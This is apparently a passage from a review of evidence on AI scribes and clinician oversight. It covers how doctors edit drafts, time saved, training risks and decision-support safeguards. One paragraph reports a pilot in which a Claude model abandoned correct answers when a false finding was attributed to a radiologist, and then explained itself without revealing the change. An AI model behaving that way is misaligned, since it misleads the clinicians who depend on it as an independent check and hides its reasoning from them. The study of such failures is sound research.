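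This evidence is weaker than it looks because the new wording was also longer, averaging 5.45 words per section, up from 3.8. We calculate from these averages that hedging terms rose only from about 2.9 to 3.0 per hundred words. The researchers also scored whether each edit made the text more or less certain, but their list has 386 terms for uncertainty and only 46 for certainty. Adding words would therefore tend to make a section score as more uncertain.

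Individual substitutions show more convincingly that clinicians sometimes tone down overconfident wording. The most common, made 71 times, changed "likely" to "possibly". But the data don't show that edited notes are much more cautious overall. The main comparison also leaves out most of the editing, because it covers the 52,542 sentences that clinicians reworded but not the 216,199 they deleted or the 165,939 they added.

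Clinicians also introduce language that patients may find hurtful. In the study of stigmatizing language, Zhou and colleagues searched 66,297 pairs of draft and final sections for 251 words and phrases that can sound judgemental. At least one appeared in 21.4% of drafts and 24.0% of final versions. Editing introduced such language into 4,074 sections that had none and removed all of it from 2,371.

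Many of the matches are probably harmless. The word "control" made up a third of the matches in the drafts, and doctors often use it in phrases such as "blood pressure control". The list also includes "failure", as in heart failure, and "declined", which a doctor may need to write if a patient turned down a vaccine.

Other additions are harder to defend. "Apparently", which can suggest that the doctor doubts the patient's account, appeared 1,148 times in the final text but was not among the 30 most common terms in the drafts. "Refused" also became more common, and clinicians added "poor historian" 11 times, a term for a patient who gives an unreliable account. Doctors seldom say such things in front of the patient, which may be why a scribe that works from the conversation rarely writes them. Clinicians also removed some harsh words, including "drunk" and "unpleasant", but a hospital can't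 assume that the signed note is always kinder or fairer than the draft.

### Facts the model never had

Some edits add information that was in neither the recording nor anything else the AI scribe received. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) calls these edits ungrounded. For example, a clinician may add a laboratory result that arrived after the visit, or something a colleague said in the corridor. An edit is grounded if the scribe's input supports it, as when a clinician adds a symptom that the patient mentioned but the scribe left out.

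The researchers studied the assessment and plan from 30,000 American visits between 2023 and 2026, and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one ungrounded edit. A tagging program built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 flagged 57% of the notes. One of the researchers then checked 20 notes and judged that 80% of the flags were correct. Multiplying the two gives the estimate:

0.57 × 0.80 = 0.456

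Because the check covered only 20 notes, if 16 of the 20 flags are correct, the true share of correct flags could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, which would put the estimate between 33% and 52%. The calculation also assumes that the program missed no ungrounded edits in the notes it didn't flag, and any it missed would raise the estimate.

Five of the six authors list an affiliation with Abridge, which sells an ambient scribe. The result suits a vendor, because an edit that adds outside information doesn't count as the software's mistake. But even the lower end of the range would mean that clinicians added information to a third of these notes that the model had no access to.

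Comparing the note with the transcript could not have supplied that information. Suppose a doctor and patient agree to continue lisinopril, a blood pressure medicine, and the scribe correctly writes "continue lisinopril". An hour later the laboratory reports a dangerously high potassium level, which lisinopril can make worse, so the doctor changes the plan to "stop lisinopril, repeat potassium tomorrow". A checker that had only the transcript would approve the dangerous draft and flag the doctor's correction as unsupported. A better model or a perfect recording wouldn't help, because nobody mentioned the potassium during the visit.

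In the same study, Jeong and colleagues tried training models to imitate such edits. They had three small open models summarise hospital stays, used GPT-5.5 to edit the drafts to match physicians' summaries, and then trained each small model on the edited versions. The trained models covered more of the physicians' content but also made more statements that the patient's notes didn't support. The average accuracy score for one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. The models had apparently learned to include the kinds of details that physicians know, and invented them when the notes had none.

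Removing the ungrounded edits before training largely solved the problem. Nurse practitioners compared summaries of ten hospital stays without knowing which model had written them. In eight cases, they judged the original model's summary better supported than that of the model trained on all the edits. The model trained without the ungrounded edits did as well as the original or better in nine. The edits were simulated, and some statements may have looked unsupported only because the database lacked the relevant note. Even so, a vendor that trains its scribe to copy everything clinicians add could make it hallucinate more.

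The share of ungrounded edits depends on what the model receives. A scribe with access to laboratory results could have flagged the potassium. Several Irvine clinicians had also started to say more of their findings aloud, such as "lungs are clear" or that a rash was on the right arm, so that the scribe could record them. Some summed up the plan for each problem at the end of the visit. This gives the scribe and any later checker more information, although Guo and colleagues warn that medical language spoken for the scribe to record may confuse the patient.

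A doctor who says more during the visit still can't cover what happens after it, or a suspicion they would rather not voice yet. Ungrounded edits can also be wrong, because doctors sometimes misremember. Jeong and colleagues point out that these edits aren't necessarily inaccurate, but the study didn't test how many were accurate.

### Notes with and without a clinician's revision

The most encouraging figure on human review comes from a speech recognition study that O'Kane and colleagues cite, in which review reduced the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The physicians in the planted-error study did far worse with AI-written messages.

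Dictated text is probably easier to review than a model's draft. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, which a reader notices even without remembering the visit. The doctor also composed the text and knows what it should say. Many dictation services have a professional transcriptionist correct the text before the doctor signs it, so two people may review it, one of them trained to find errors. The result shows that people can correct a very faulty draft, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many mistakes a busy doctor will find alone in fluent text.

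A Korean study of emergency department discharge notes for 50 cases compared 300 notes that doctors wrote themselves, 300 unedited drafts from a language model, and 300 drafts that doctors had revised. The revised drafts scored higher than the notes doctors wrote themselves, but the unedited drafts scored higher than the revised ones on completeness.

The first result supports giving doctors a draft to work from. It doesn't show that their revisions improved the draft, since the draft may already have been better than what they would have written. The comparison with the unedited drafts tests the effect of revision, and raters judged the revised notes less complete.

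Deleting text from a draft can lower its completeness score, but whether the deletion harms the patient depends on what the doctor removed. Deleting six normal test results so that the one abnormal result stands out makes the note more useful, while deleting the advice to come back if the fever returns may endanger the patient.

The amount of editing is no better a measure of quality. In the New York University comparison, the model's summaries received less editing than the physicians' but still ended up with more invented statements.

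EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* reports that, in the test of eleven scribes on primary care cases, the scribes fell furthest behind the human note-takers on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. Irvine clinicians were often trying to improve these same qualities when they added specialist detail and rearranged paragraphs. But comparing drafts with human-written notes can't show whether a clinician's revision would have closed the gaps.

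To judge a revision, a rater needs the draft, the signed note and a record of what happened at the visit. The rater can then count separately the errors the clinician corrected, the errors they introduced and the needed facts they deleted. A single score could rise because a doctor tidied the plan, even if the doctor also accidentally deleted a penicillin allergy.

Raters also have to decide which readers' needs count. In the Irvine notes, clinicians often shortened or removed details of patients' social circumstances, such as transport needs, and Guo and colleagues suggest they did so to keep notes manageable. A doctor treating a sore throat doesn't need a paragraph about bus routes, but if the patient then misses two follow-up appointments, a colleague may find no other explanation in the record.

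## What review costs in time and training

Every minute a clinician spends checking a draft reduces the time the software saves. Studies of AI scribes in daily use measure the net time saved, whether clinicians review the drafts carefully, hurriedly or not at all. They report total time on notes and don't separate reading a draft from typing, so they can't show how long the review takes.

### Time saved with current review

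The strongest evidence comes from *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial that ran for two months from November 2024. Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to a scribe called Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. Physicians assigned to Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Those assigned to DAX spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two products' confidence intervals overlap, so the trial is weak evidence that Nabla saves more time than DAX.

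Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which probably lowered the average time saved. If the whole Nabla saving came from the 29.5% of visits in which physicians used it, they saved about 32% of their note time in those visits. But they may have chosen the visits where a scribe helps most, so using it in every visit might save less time per visit.

Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues' *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (2026), the largest study, covered 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres between June 2023 and August 2025, of whom 1,809 received access to a scribe. Most of these adopters had volunteered, so they may have differed from their colleagues from the start. The study therefore compared how each group's times changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Adopters' documentation time fell from 2.68 to 2.57 hours per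 eight hours of scheduled patients, while the other clinicians' time rose from 2.55 to 2.66 hours. The difference between those changes is 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes. Statistical adjustment raised the estimate to 16.0 minutes, a 10% reduction.

Total time in the record system, which includes work such as messages and test results, fell by only 13.4 minutes, or 3%. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved time on other tasks, such as checking notes for accuracy, but did not measure this. Work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes, which could be due to chance.

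These averages include adopters who rarely or never used the scribe. Only 32% were known to use it in at least half of their visits, and they spent 27.3 fewer minutes on documentation and 21.3 fewer minutes in the record system overall.

Resident physicians, who are still training in their specialty, appeared to gain far more. They spent 94.4 fewer minutes on documentation and 113.9 fewer in the record system per eight scheduled hours. However, only 37 residents had access to a scribe, and they saw about nine patients a week. If each visit took half an hour, the documentation saving would be about 53 minutes a week. These residents also started slower than their colleagues, at 6.2 hours of documentation per eight scheduled hours compared with 5.0, and ended level with them at 4.9. Some of the improvement may therefore be slower residents catching up as they gained experience.

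Raka and colleagues write that residents saved nearly seven times as much time as the average adopter, but they compare residents' savings in documentation time with the average adopter's savings in total time in the record. On the same measure, residents saved about six times the average in documentation time and eight and a half times the average in total time.

Most other studies also found that scribes save some time. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* analysed 10,336 encounters and found that physicians spent 72.6 fewer seconds per encounter on documentation when they used a scribe, a 28% reduction. That would save about 24 minutes in an eight-hour shift with 20 patients. The study counted only time during the shift, so it would miss any time physicians spent finishing notes at home.

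*Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared 125 scribe users with 478 similar clinicians at the University of Chicago. The scribe users spent less time on notes per appointment, but their after-hours documentation did not change.

Results from Jefferson Health, an American health system, look better. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports that after-hours work fell by up to 16.6%. That is the largest effect, so the average was probably smaller. *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (Patient Safety Learning, 2026) summarises a hospital study that also found a lighter documentation burden. The study compared staff at several sites before and after they got a scribe, so any other changes over the same period could also explain the result.

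An AI scribe can save one clinician time but give the next doctor more to read. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, describes a study in which clinicians spent modestly less time documenting but produced longer notes.

Tan and Heng (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, had observers time nine clinicians in Singapore across 169 consultations instead of relying on software logs. Documentation took 4.5 minutes per consultation with the hospital's own AI scribe and 5.3 minutes without it, but total time per patient barely changed.

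### One extra minute per note

If a doctor sees 16 patients in eight hours and uses a scribe for all of them, one extra minute of checking per note adds up to 16 minutes, more than the 13.4 minutes the average adopter saved at the five centres.

Clinicians saved the 13.4 minutes even after their usual checking, and the extra minute comes on top of that checking. The calculation shows only that much more checking than they do now would use up the average saving.

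It doesn't show that their current checking is adequate either. When doctors sign drafts without reading them, the scribe appears to save more time, so part of the measured saving would disappear if a hospital persuaded them to read the drafts.

The table shows how much extra checking would cancel out the time saved in different settings. The figures for the five centres assume 16 visits, with a draft to check after each one.

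| Setting | Time saved | Extra checking per note that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Five centres, all adopters | 13.4 minutes per eight scheduled hours | 50 seconds |
| Five centres, scribe used in at least half of visits | 21.3 minutes per eight scheduled hours | 80 seconds |
| Emergency department | 72.6 seconds per encounter | 73 seconds |
| Singapore outpatient clinics | 0.8 minutes per consultation | 48 seconds |

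The first two figures are probably too low, because adopters did not use the scribe in every visit. A doctor who uses it for eight of the 16 patients has only eight drafts to check and could spend 100 extra seconds on each before using up the 13.4 minutes saved.

A hospital might still decide that the extra minute is worthwhile if it prevents serious errors, but nobody seems to have measured how many errors it would catch. Clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues spent 11.4 minutes per review and still found only half of the omissions, so one minute of general rereading may achieve little. Checking every dose against the record might be a better use of that minute.

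### How much work it takes to edit a draft

Review time is easier to observe in simulated visits. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care clinicians spent 36.3% of the encounter on documentation without a scribe and 11.2% with one, including time reviewing and editing the draft. In a 15-minute visit, documentation time would fall from about 5.4 minutes to 1.7. The encounters were not significantly shorter overall. In real practice, clinicians may need longer for each note if they leave the drafts until evening.

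The work of review also depends on how the doctor edits the draft. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited some drafts by hand, and corrected others by telling the model what to change. Giving instructions took less effort than editing by hand but introduced errors. A doctor who corrects a draft this way must therefore check the new version too, which uses up some of the time saved.

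Research on replies to patients' messages shows that providers also spend time reading drafts they don't use. New York University's Stern School of Business reports that providers in one health system started from the AI draft in 19.4% of the cases where they saw one. Their median response time was 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, a saving of 24 seconds. They rejected about four drafts for every one they used, so spending more than about six seconds on each rejected draft would cancel the saving.

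This may help explain a result in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026). Clinicians replied faster when they used the drafts, but adopting the tool was linked to longer turnaround times overall, and after-hours work did not fall. Clinicians may also have used drafts mainly for messages that were easy to answer anyway.

Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, describes a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which changes to clinical interpretation took the most time per message, while scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were so common. A system that could see the clinic's calendar might remove many of the scheduling edits, but the clinical ones need a doctor's judgement.

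### Whether editing a message takes longer than writing one

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (July 2026) said that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would spend writing the replies themselves. The underlying study, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues' *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), compared model drafts with replies that clinicians had written independently, and estimated how much a clinician would have to change the drafts to match those replies. It did not measure how long clinicians took to edit or write.

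They matched the draft and the clinician's reply sentence by sentence and treated the F1 score as the expected reduction in editing work. Here precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft contains.

Suppose a draft has ten sentences, and two of them match sentences in the five-sentence reply the clinician would have written herself. The draft's precision is 0.20, its recall is 0.40 and its F1 score is about 0.27. To use the draft, she deletes eight sentences and writes three, instead of writing five from scratch. Whether this saves time depends on how quickly she can read the ten sentences and decide which to keep, and F1 doesn't measure that.

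The best models reduced expected edits by 25% to 26%. One was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, given a prompt that explained what clinicians usually cover in a reply. Drafts often lacked the questions a clinician would ask. For a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who took an acid reflux drug, one draft suggested changing her diet, while the physician asked if she might be pregnant.

The researchers also tested one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, and this reduced the expected edits by only 24%. A low score therefore often reflects differences in how clinicians would answer the same message rather than a bad draft. A busy clinician might also send a sound reply that she would have worded differently, so the method may overestimate how much editing she would do.

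Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that drafts will help substantially only once physicians edit less than 30% of the content. He also says colleagues report saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. The Dartmouth study left measuring the actual time spent editing to future work, so it doesn't establish that editing takes longer than writing. In the New York timings, clinicians seemed to save a little time when they chose to use a draft.

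### What trainees may not learn

When a trainee writes a note, she has to decide which facts matter, how they fit together and why they justify the plan. Raka and colleagues argue that trainees develop clinical reasoning partly through this work. A student who has read 200 good drafts about chest pain may recognise a good note without being able to work out a diagnosis herself.

Relying on the software poses three risks to doctors' skills. Deskilling is losing an ability the doctor once had, never-skilling is failing to develop it at all, and mis-skilling is unconsciously adopting the software's errors and biases. Never-skilling is a particular worry for students because they have no earlier habit of unaided reasoning to return to.

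The evidence for these risks is indirect. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, found that none of six published evaluations of scribes in real use followed clinicians' reasoning or learning over time. Scribes could even help trainees who spend the saved time with patients or supervisors. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, junior doctors who tried a scribe in simulated ward rounds hoped it would save them time. One said that a complex discharge summary could take more than 30 minutes. Some of that time goes into reasoning, but some probably goes into copying and formatting, which teach little.

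In October 2026, Raka and colleagues proposed teaching review as a skill in its own right, with four parts.

| Skill | What the trainee learns to do | Example exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection | Find and correct invented, missing or misattributed facts | Correct a draft with planted errors after a simulated visit |
| Clinical reconciliation | Judge whether a note reflects the reasoning behind the visit | Reorganise a note whose facts are right but whose priorities are wrong, and explain the changes |
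| Independent generation | Write a sound note without AI | Write regular "AI-off" notes |
| Trust calibration | Judge when to rely on a draft, and on one's own checking | Estimate how many errors one caught, then compare with the true number |

Under the proposal, students would first learn to write notes unaided and only later review drafts. Raka and colleagues say it is still an open question when students should switch. A trainee who writes an "AI-off" note gives up the time the scribe would have saved her.

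Nobody has tested the framework. Its exercises might improve error detection in a simulation but have little effect on a trainee with ten notes to sign at the end of a shift. Raka and colleagues searched public material from the 25 American medical schools with the most federal research funding and found only two that had formally built AI into the core curriculum by May 2026. None of the curricula they found specifically covered ambient scribes.

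### Whether a lighter workload improves care

Supporters of scribes can reply with Coiera and Fraile-Navarro's argument that an imperfect scribe might still make care safer by relieving overworked clinicians. This argument holds only if scribes reduce exhaustion and less exhausted clinicians provide better care.

There is fair evidence that AI scribes reduce physician burnout. In the randomised trial, scores on the Mini-Z, a survey of burnout and working conditions that runs from 10 to 50, improved by 2.83 points with DAX and 2.69 with Nabla relative to the control group. Work exhaustion, measured on a four-point scale, fell by 0.32 points with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla, though the Nabla result could be due to chance. The physicians knew whether they had a scribe, which may have affected their answers. Lukac and colleagues say that larger trials need to confirm these results.

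DAX users reported feeling better although they saved little or no time. They may have been relieved not to write every note from scratch, even if checking the drafts took just as long. If so, a hospital that asks for more careful review could lose the time saving but keep some of the benefit to its staff, though the trial did not test this.

Other studies also found improvements. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites a pooled 0.44-point reduction in work exhaustion. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, volunteers from six American health systems reported less burnout after using a scribe for 30 days, but the study had no control group. Trainees seem to benefit too. In a Yale pilot cited by Raka and colleagues, 47 trainees' average mental workload score fell from 56.3 to 43.3 after two months. None of these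 studies shows whether the relief lasts for years.

The evidence that patients benefit is much weaker. Ekstrom notes that doctors with burnout report making more errors, but making a serious error can also contribute to burnout. In the Singapore study, clinicians made eye contact for 77.1% of the consultation, up from 69.6%. Of 39 patients surveyed after visits with the scribe, 27 agreed that the doctor had focused on them more. These are improvements in the visit, but they don't show that patients received safer treatment.

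The benefit also depends on how hospitals use the time saved. An editorial on the five-centre study, quoted in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, warns that hospitals risk wasting that time if they simply schedule more visits. None of the five centres required clinicians to book extra patients in return for a scribe. Clinicians who adopted one still saw about one more patient every two weeks, and Rotenstein and colleagues estimate the added revenue at $167 per clinician per month.

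## Oversight arrangements tested in clinical decision support

A clinician who can reject the output is the basic safeguard both for software that suggests diagnoses or warns about drugs and for AI scribes. Researchers have tested several ways to strengthen this safeguard in decision support, but have done much less testing with notes.

These results don't apply directly to note review. A decision-support tool usually presents one recommendation at a time, and the clinician can answer the same question herself and compare. A long note can contain hundreds of statements, all of which she accepts with one signature. She also usually has the evidence for a recommendation in front of her, but often doesn't have the evidence for what a note says.

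Still, each arrangement has a rough counterpart in a note editor.

| Arrangement in decision support | Counterpart in a note editor |
|---|---|
| An alert interrupts the clinician | The editor highlights doubtful statements and likely omissions |
| The clinician answers first, then sees the advice | The doctor writes down her main findings and plan before opening the draft |
| The software explains its advice or shows its confidence | Each sentence links to its source or has a colour for confidence |
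| A second person or program reviews the case | A colleague, a scribe or another model checks the draft |
| The software withholds advice that may be wrong | The editor leaves a line or section blank for the doctor |

### Alerts and how often clinicians override them

Interruptive alerts are pop-ups that clinicians have to deal with before continuing. Hospitals used them long before language models, mostly to warn about drug interactions and allergies. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites one American health system where they appeared 53,106 times a month on the inpatient wards and took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time. That is an average of just under five seconds per alert, which is hardly enough time to check a patient's record.

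Clinicians override most of these alerts, dismissing the warning and carrying on. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* gives override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each warning as the number of warnings grows.

*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may be a justified decision or a response to a duplicate message, so a high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are careless. At one medical centre, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. At that rate, a doctor could correctly override about 44 of the 48. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based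 on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, so she might override the other four too. The centre withdrew and redesigned the system, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and made clinicians more willing to accept the system.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tried to avoid this problem with AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that each time a clinician finishes typing in an important field, the model reads the record so far and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow rings a bell that the clinician may ignore, and red opens a warning that they must acknowledge.

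Penda needed several attempts to set the timing and thresholds. In early tests, the model read the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable changing it. The first version also gave too many red warnings about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that rule but kept red warnings for missing vital signs.

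Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. The physicians who counted the errors judged them from the clinicians' records, so some of the improvement may reflect better record-keeping.

A later randomised trial at the same network, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes. It assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Expert reviewers rated the notes of clinicians with the tool as more comprehensive. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, and the adjusted difference could easily be due to chance.

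The trial also tracked responses to 1,000 red alerts. Experts judged 92% of the alerts to be at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% fully and 57.3% partly, and did not follow the other 23.2%. That is a much better response than most drug alerts get, although following advice "partly" may mean doing very little of it. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

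A note editor can highlight doubtful statements without interrupting the doctor's work. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, the three clinicians found about half of the omissions unaided. In 37 reviews with highlights, they marked 60.3% of the omissions themselves, an increase that could be due to chance. The share rises to 79.0% when omissions marked only by the software are included. Reviews with highlights took no longer than those without.

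The highlights don't seem to have improved the finished summaries. Editing lowered the omission rate, as measured by GPT-5, by about 12 percentage points whether or not the clinician had seen highlights. The software marked about 25 possible omissions per review, but only four or five were real, so the clinicians may have had good reason to ignore many of them. All three clinicians also co-wrote the study. A larger test would need to count the errors left in the signed note, since highlights don't help the patient unless someone acts on them.

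### Asking for a judgement before showing the advice

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. To reduce anchoring, software can prompt the clinician for a provisional answer before showing its own.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether the timing of AI results affects what radiologists report. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results alongside the image, and eight saw them only after recording their own answers. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

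Answering before seeing the AI's answer seemed to help radiologists when the AI was wrong and hurt them when it was right. For findings on which experts usually agree, radiologists who answered first were correct 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were correct 94% of the time, compared with 96%. The groups were small, so these differences may be due to chance. The clearer result is that radiologists who answered first rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's, doing so for only 70 of 10,560.

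Physicians working with a chatbot were more willing to change their minds. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American physicians worked through difficult diagnostic cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians who consulted the model from the start scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing its opinion and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but the physicians who started with the model did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

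Having physicians answer before they see the model's answer doesn't reliably protect a correct answer either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions and then saw the answer of CORA, a language model that cites medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 cases where the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer 17 times. No physician in the study saw CORA's answer first, so we can't tell whether answering first reduced that number.

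For notes, the doctor could write down the main complaint, key findings, diagnosis and plan in three or four lines at the end of the visit. If she reviewed the draft that evening, she could compare it with those lines as well as her memory. No published study seems to have tested this. The lines would help her check only the facts she wrote down, so she could still miss a wrong sertraline dose. Writing them would also take time. The physicians in Everett's study spent 57 seconds longer per case when they answered first. That difference could be due to chance, but an extra minute per note would cancel the average time saved by a scribe.

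### Explanations, sources and confidence

Explanations meant to help clinicians decide whether to trust a recommendation don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalysed data from clinicians assessing possible melanomas. They did 8.4 points better with AI support than alone, and 7.1 points better when the support included explanations. The difference between the two gains may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped. With or without explanations, clinicians using the AI did slightly worse than the AI alone.

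Citations can help physicians accept correct advice, but they can also lead physicians to accept wrong advice. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, the physician switched to the correct answer in 77% of cases if they thought at least one citation supported it, and in 34% if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought at least one citation supported CORA, and in 23 of 25 if they thought none did. Chanda and colleagues relied on the physicians' own judgements of whether a citation supported the answer. Physicians already inclined to believe CORA may have read its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

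Note editors can link each sentence to the passage it came from. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a pilot in which physicians used summaries with links to the source documents to review the records of heart failure patients. Physicians who frequently relied on the summaries often worked faster and were no less accurate. This suggests that linked summaries may help physicians find information, but it doesn't show that the links help them catch false statements.

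A link could make a false statement more convincing. Suppose a draft includes "continue metformin" and links to the moment when the doctor said "you used to take metformin". A doctor who glances at the link sees the right drug name and accepts the statement, although the patient stopped taking the drug last year. Links also can't flag a fact that the draft leaves out, because there is no sentence to attach a link to.

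The X-ray experiment shows a different problem with confidence displays. Radiologists could see the AI's confidence in each finding, and a red triangle appeared at 60% or more. Those who saw the results immediately reported 48% of the findings scored between 60% and 65%, but only 20% of those between 55% and 59%. The scores were almost the same, so the triangle probably accounts for most of the difference. If a note editor used Wachter's green and yellow signals, doctors might pay far less attention to a statement that barely qualified as green than to one that fell just short. Nobody seems to have tested such colours on notes.

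### A second reader

A second reader is most useful when the two readers miss different errors. If each catches half of the errors in a draft, together they catch 75% when their misses are unrelated, but only half when they miss the same ones.

A language model can lose this independence when it receives the clinician's opinion. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. Yet in a sample of 58 cases, half from each group, its list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% of the time when it had not. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports a similar influence, which can improve the model's advice or make it dangerous.

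Roy and colleagues found that a model may also abandon a correct answer. They asked four Claude models yes-or-no questions about medical images, then presented a false finding. Claude Opus 5 abandoned 10 of its 13 correct answers when the finding was presented as a radiologist's statement, but only one when it was presented as the output of an image-analysis tool. In one case, it then described features of the image that contradicted its earlier description, and its explanation did not reveal that its answer had changed. This was a small pilot, and the two versions differed in format as well as stated source, so the attribution to a radiologist may not explain the whole effect.

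A model that checks notes should therefore compare the draft with the transcript before it receives the doctor's opinion of the draft. Researchers have tested models for checking notes, and Fox and colleagues found that the models often miss omissions. There is less evidence on human second readers, such as the scribes who correct drafts for some physicians.

A second reader's warning also has to change the first reader's mind, which the software's flags seldom did in the breast screening trial.

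### Withholding advice that may be wrong

To reduce the risk that wrong advice misleads clinicians, software could show only its high-confidence advice, an approach called selective prediction. Simulations of selective prediction usually assume that clinicians who get no advice decide as they would have without the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

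The clinicians read descriptions of real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or none. The clinicians judged how likely each condition was and chose treatments (antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD).

Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions. The other 134 saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the predictions likely to mislead them. The researchers could identify these predictions reliably because they already knew the diagnoses. They chose 28 of the 135 predictions, and only about 10% of those 28 were correct. The table shows how clinicians did on those 28.

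| | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without having the condition | Untreated despite having the condition | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 62% | 40% | 31% | 63% |
| Inaccurate predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% | 53% |
| Those predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% | 62% |

Inaccurate predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding those predictions restored five of those points. The remaining seven-point gap could be due to chance. Diagnostic accuracy, the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, recovered almost completely.

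The average does not show that the kind of mistake changed. Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about its original level, but clinicians still left 42% of the conditions that needed treatment untreated, compared with 31% when they worked alone. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful mistake in these patients. Missed diagnoses also rose, from 39% to 46%, but that increase was not statistically significant.

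The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that "defers to you" did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, but some may still have taken it as a sign that the patient didn't. The predictions they could see may also have made the predicted conditions come to mind more easily. The English screening readers made a similar mistake when they missed cancers that their software had left unmarked.

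Familiarity with decision support tools may lessen the effect of an AI's deferral on treatment. When the AI deferred, the share of conditions left untreated rose from 30% to 43% among clinicians who had never used decision support at work, but only from 35% to 37% among those who had. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so experience with the software may not explain the difference.

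The experiment has other limits. The cases were online descriptions, and the unaided ones always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. In real use, no one would know in advance which predictions were wrong, so the system would also withhold some good advice. Good advice did help here. On the other 107 predictions, which were mostly right and which both AI groups saw, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% in one group and 83% in the other.

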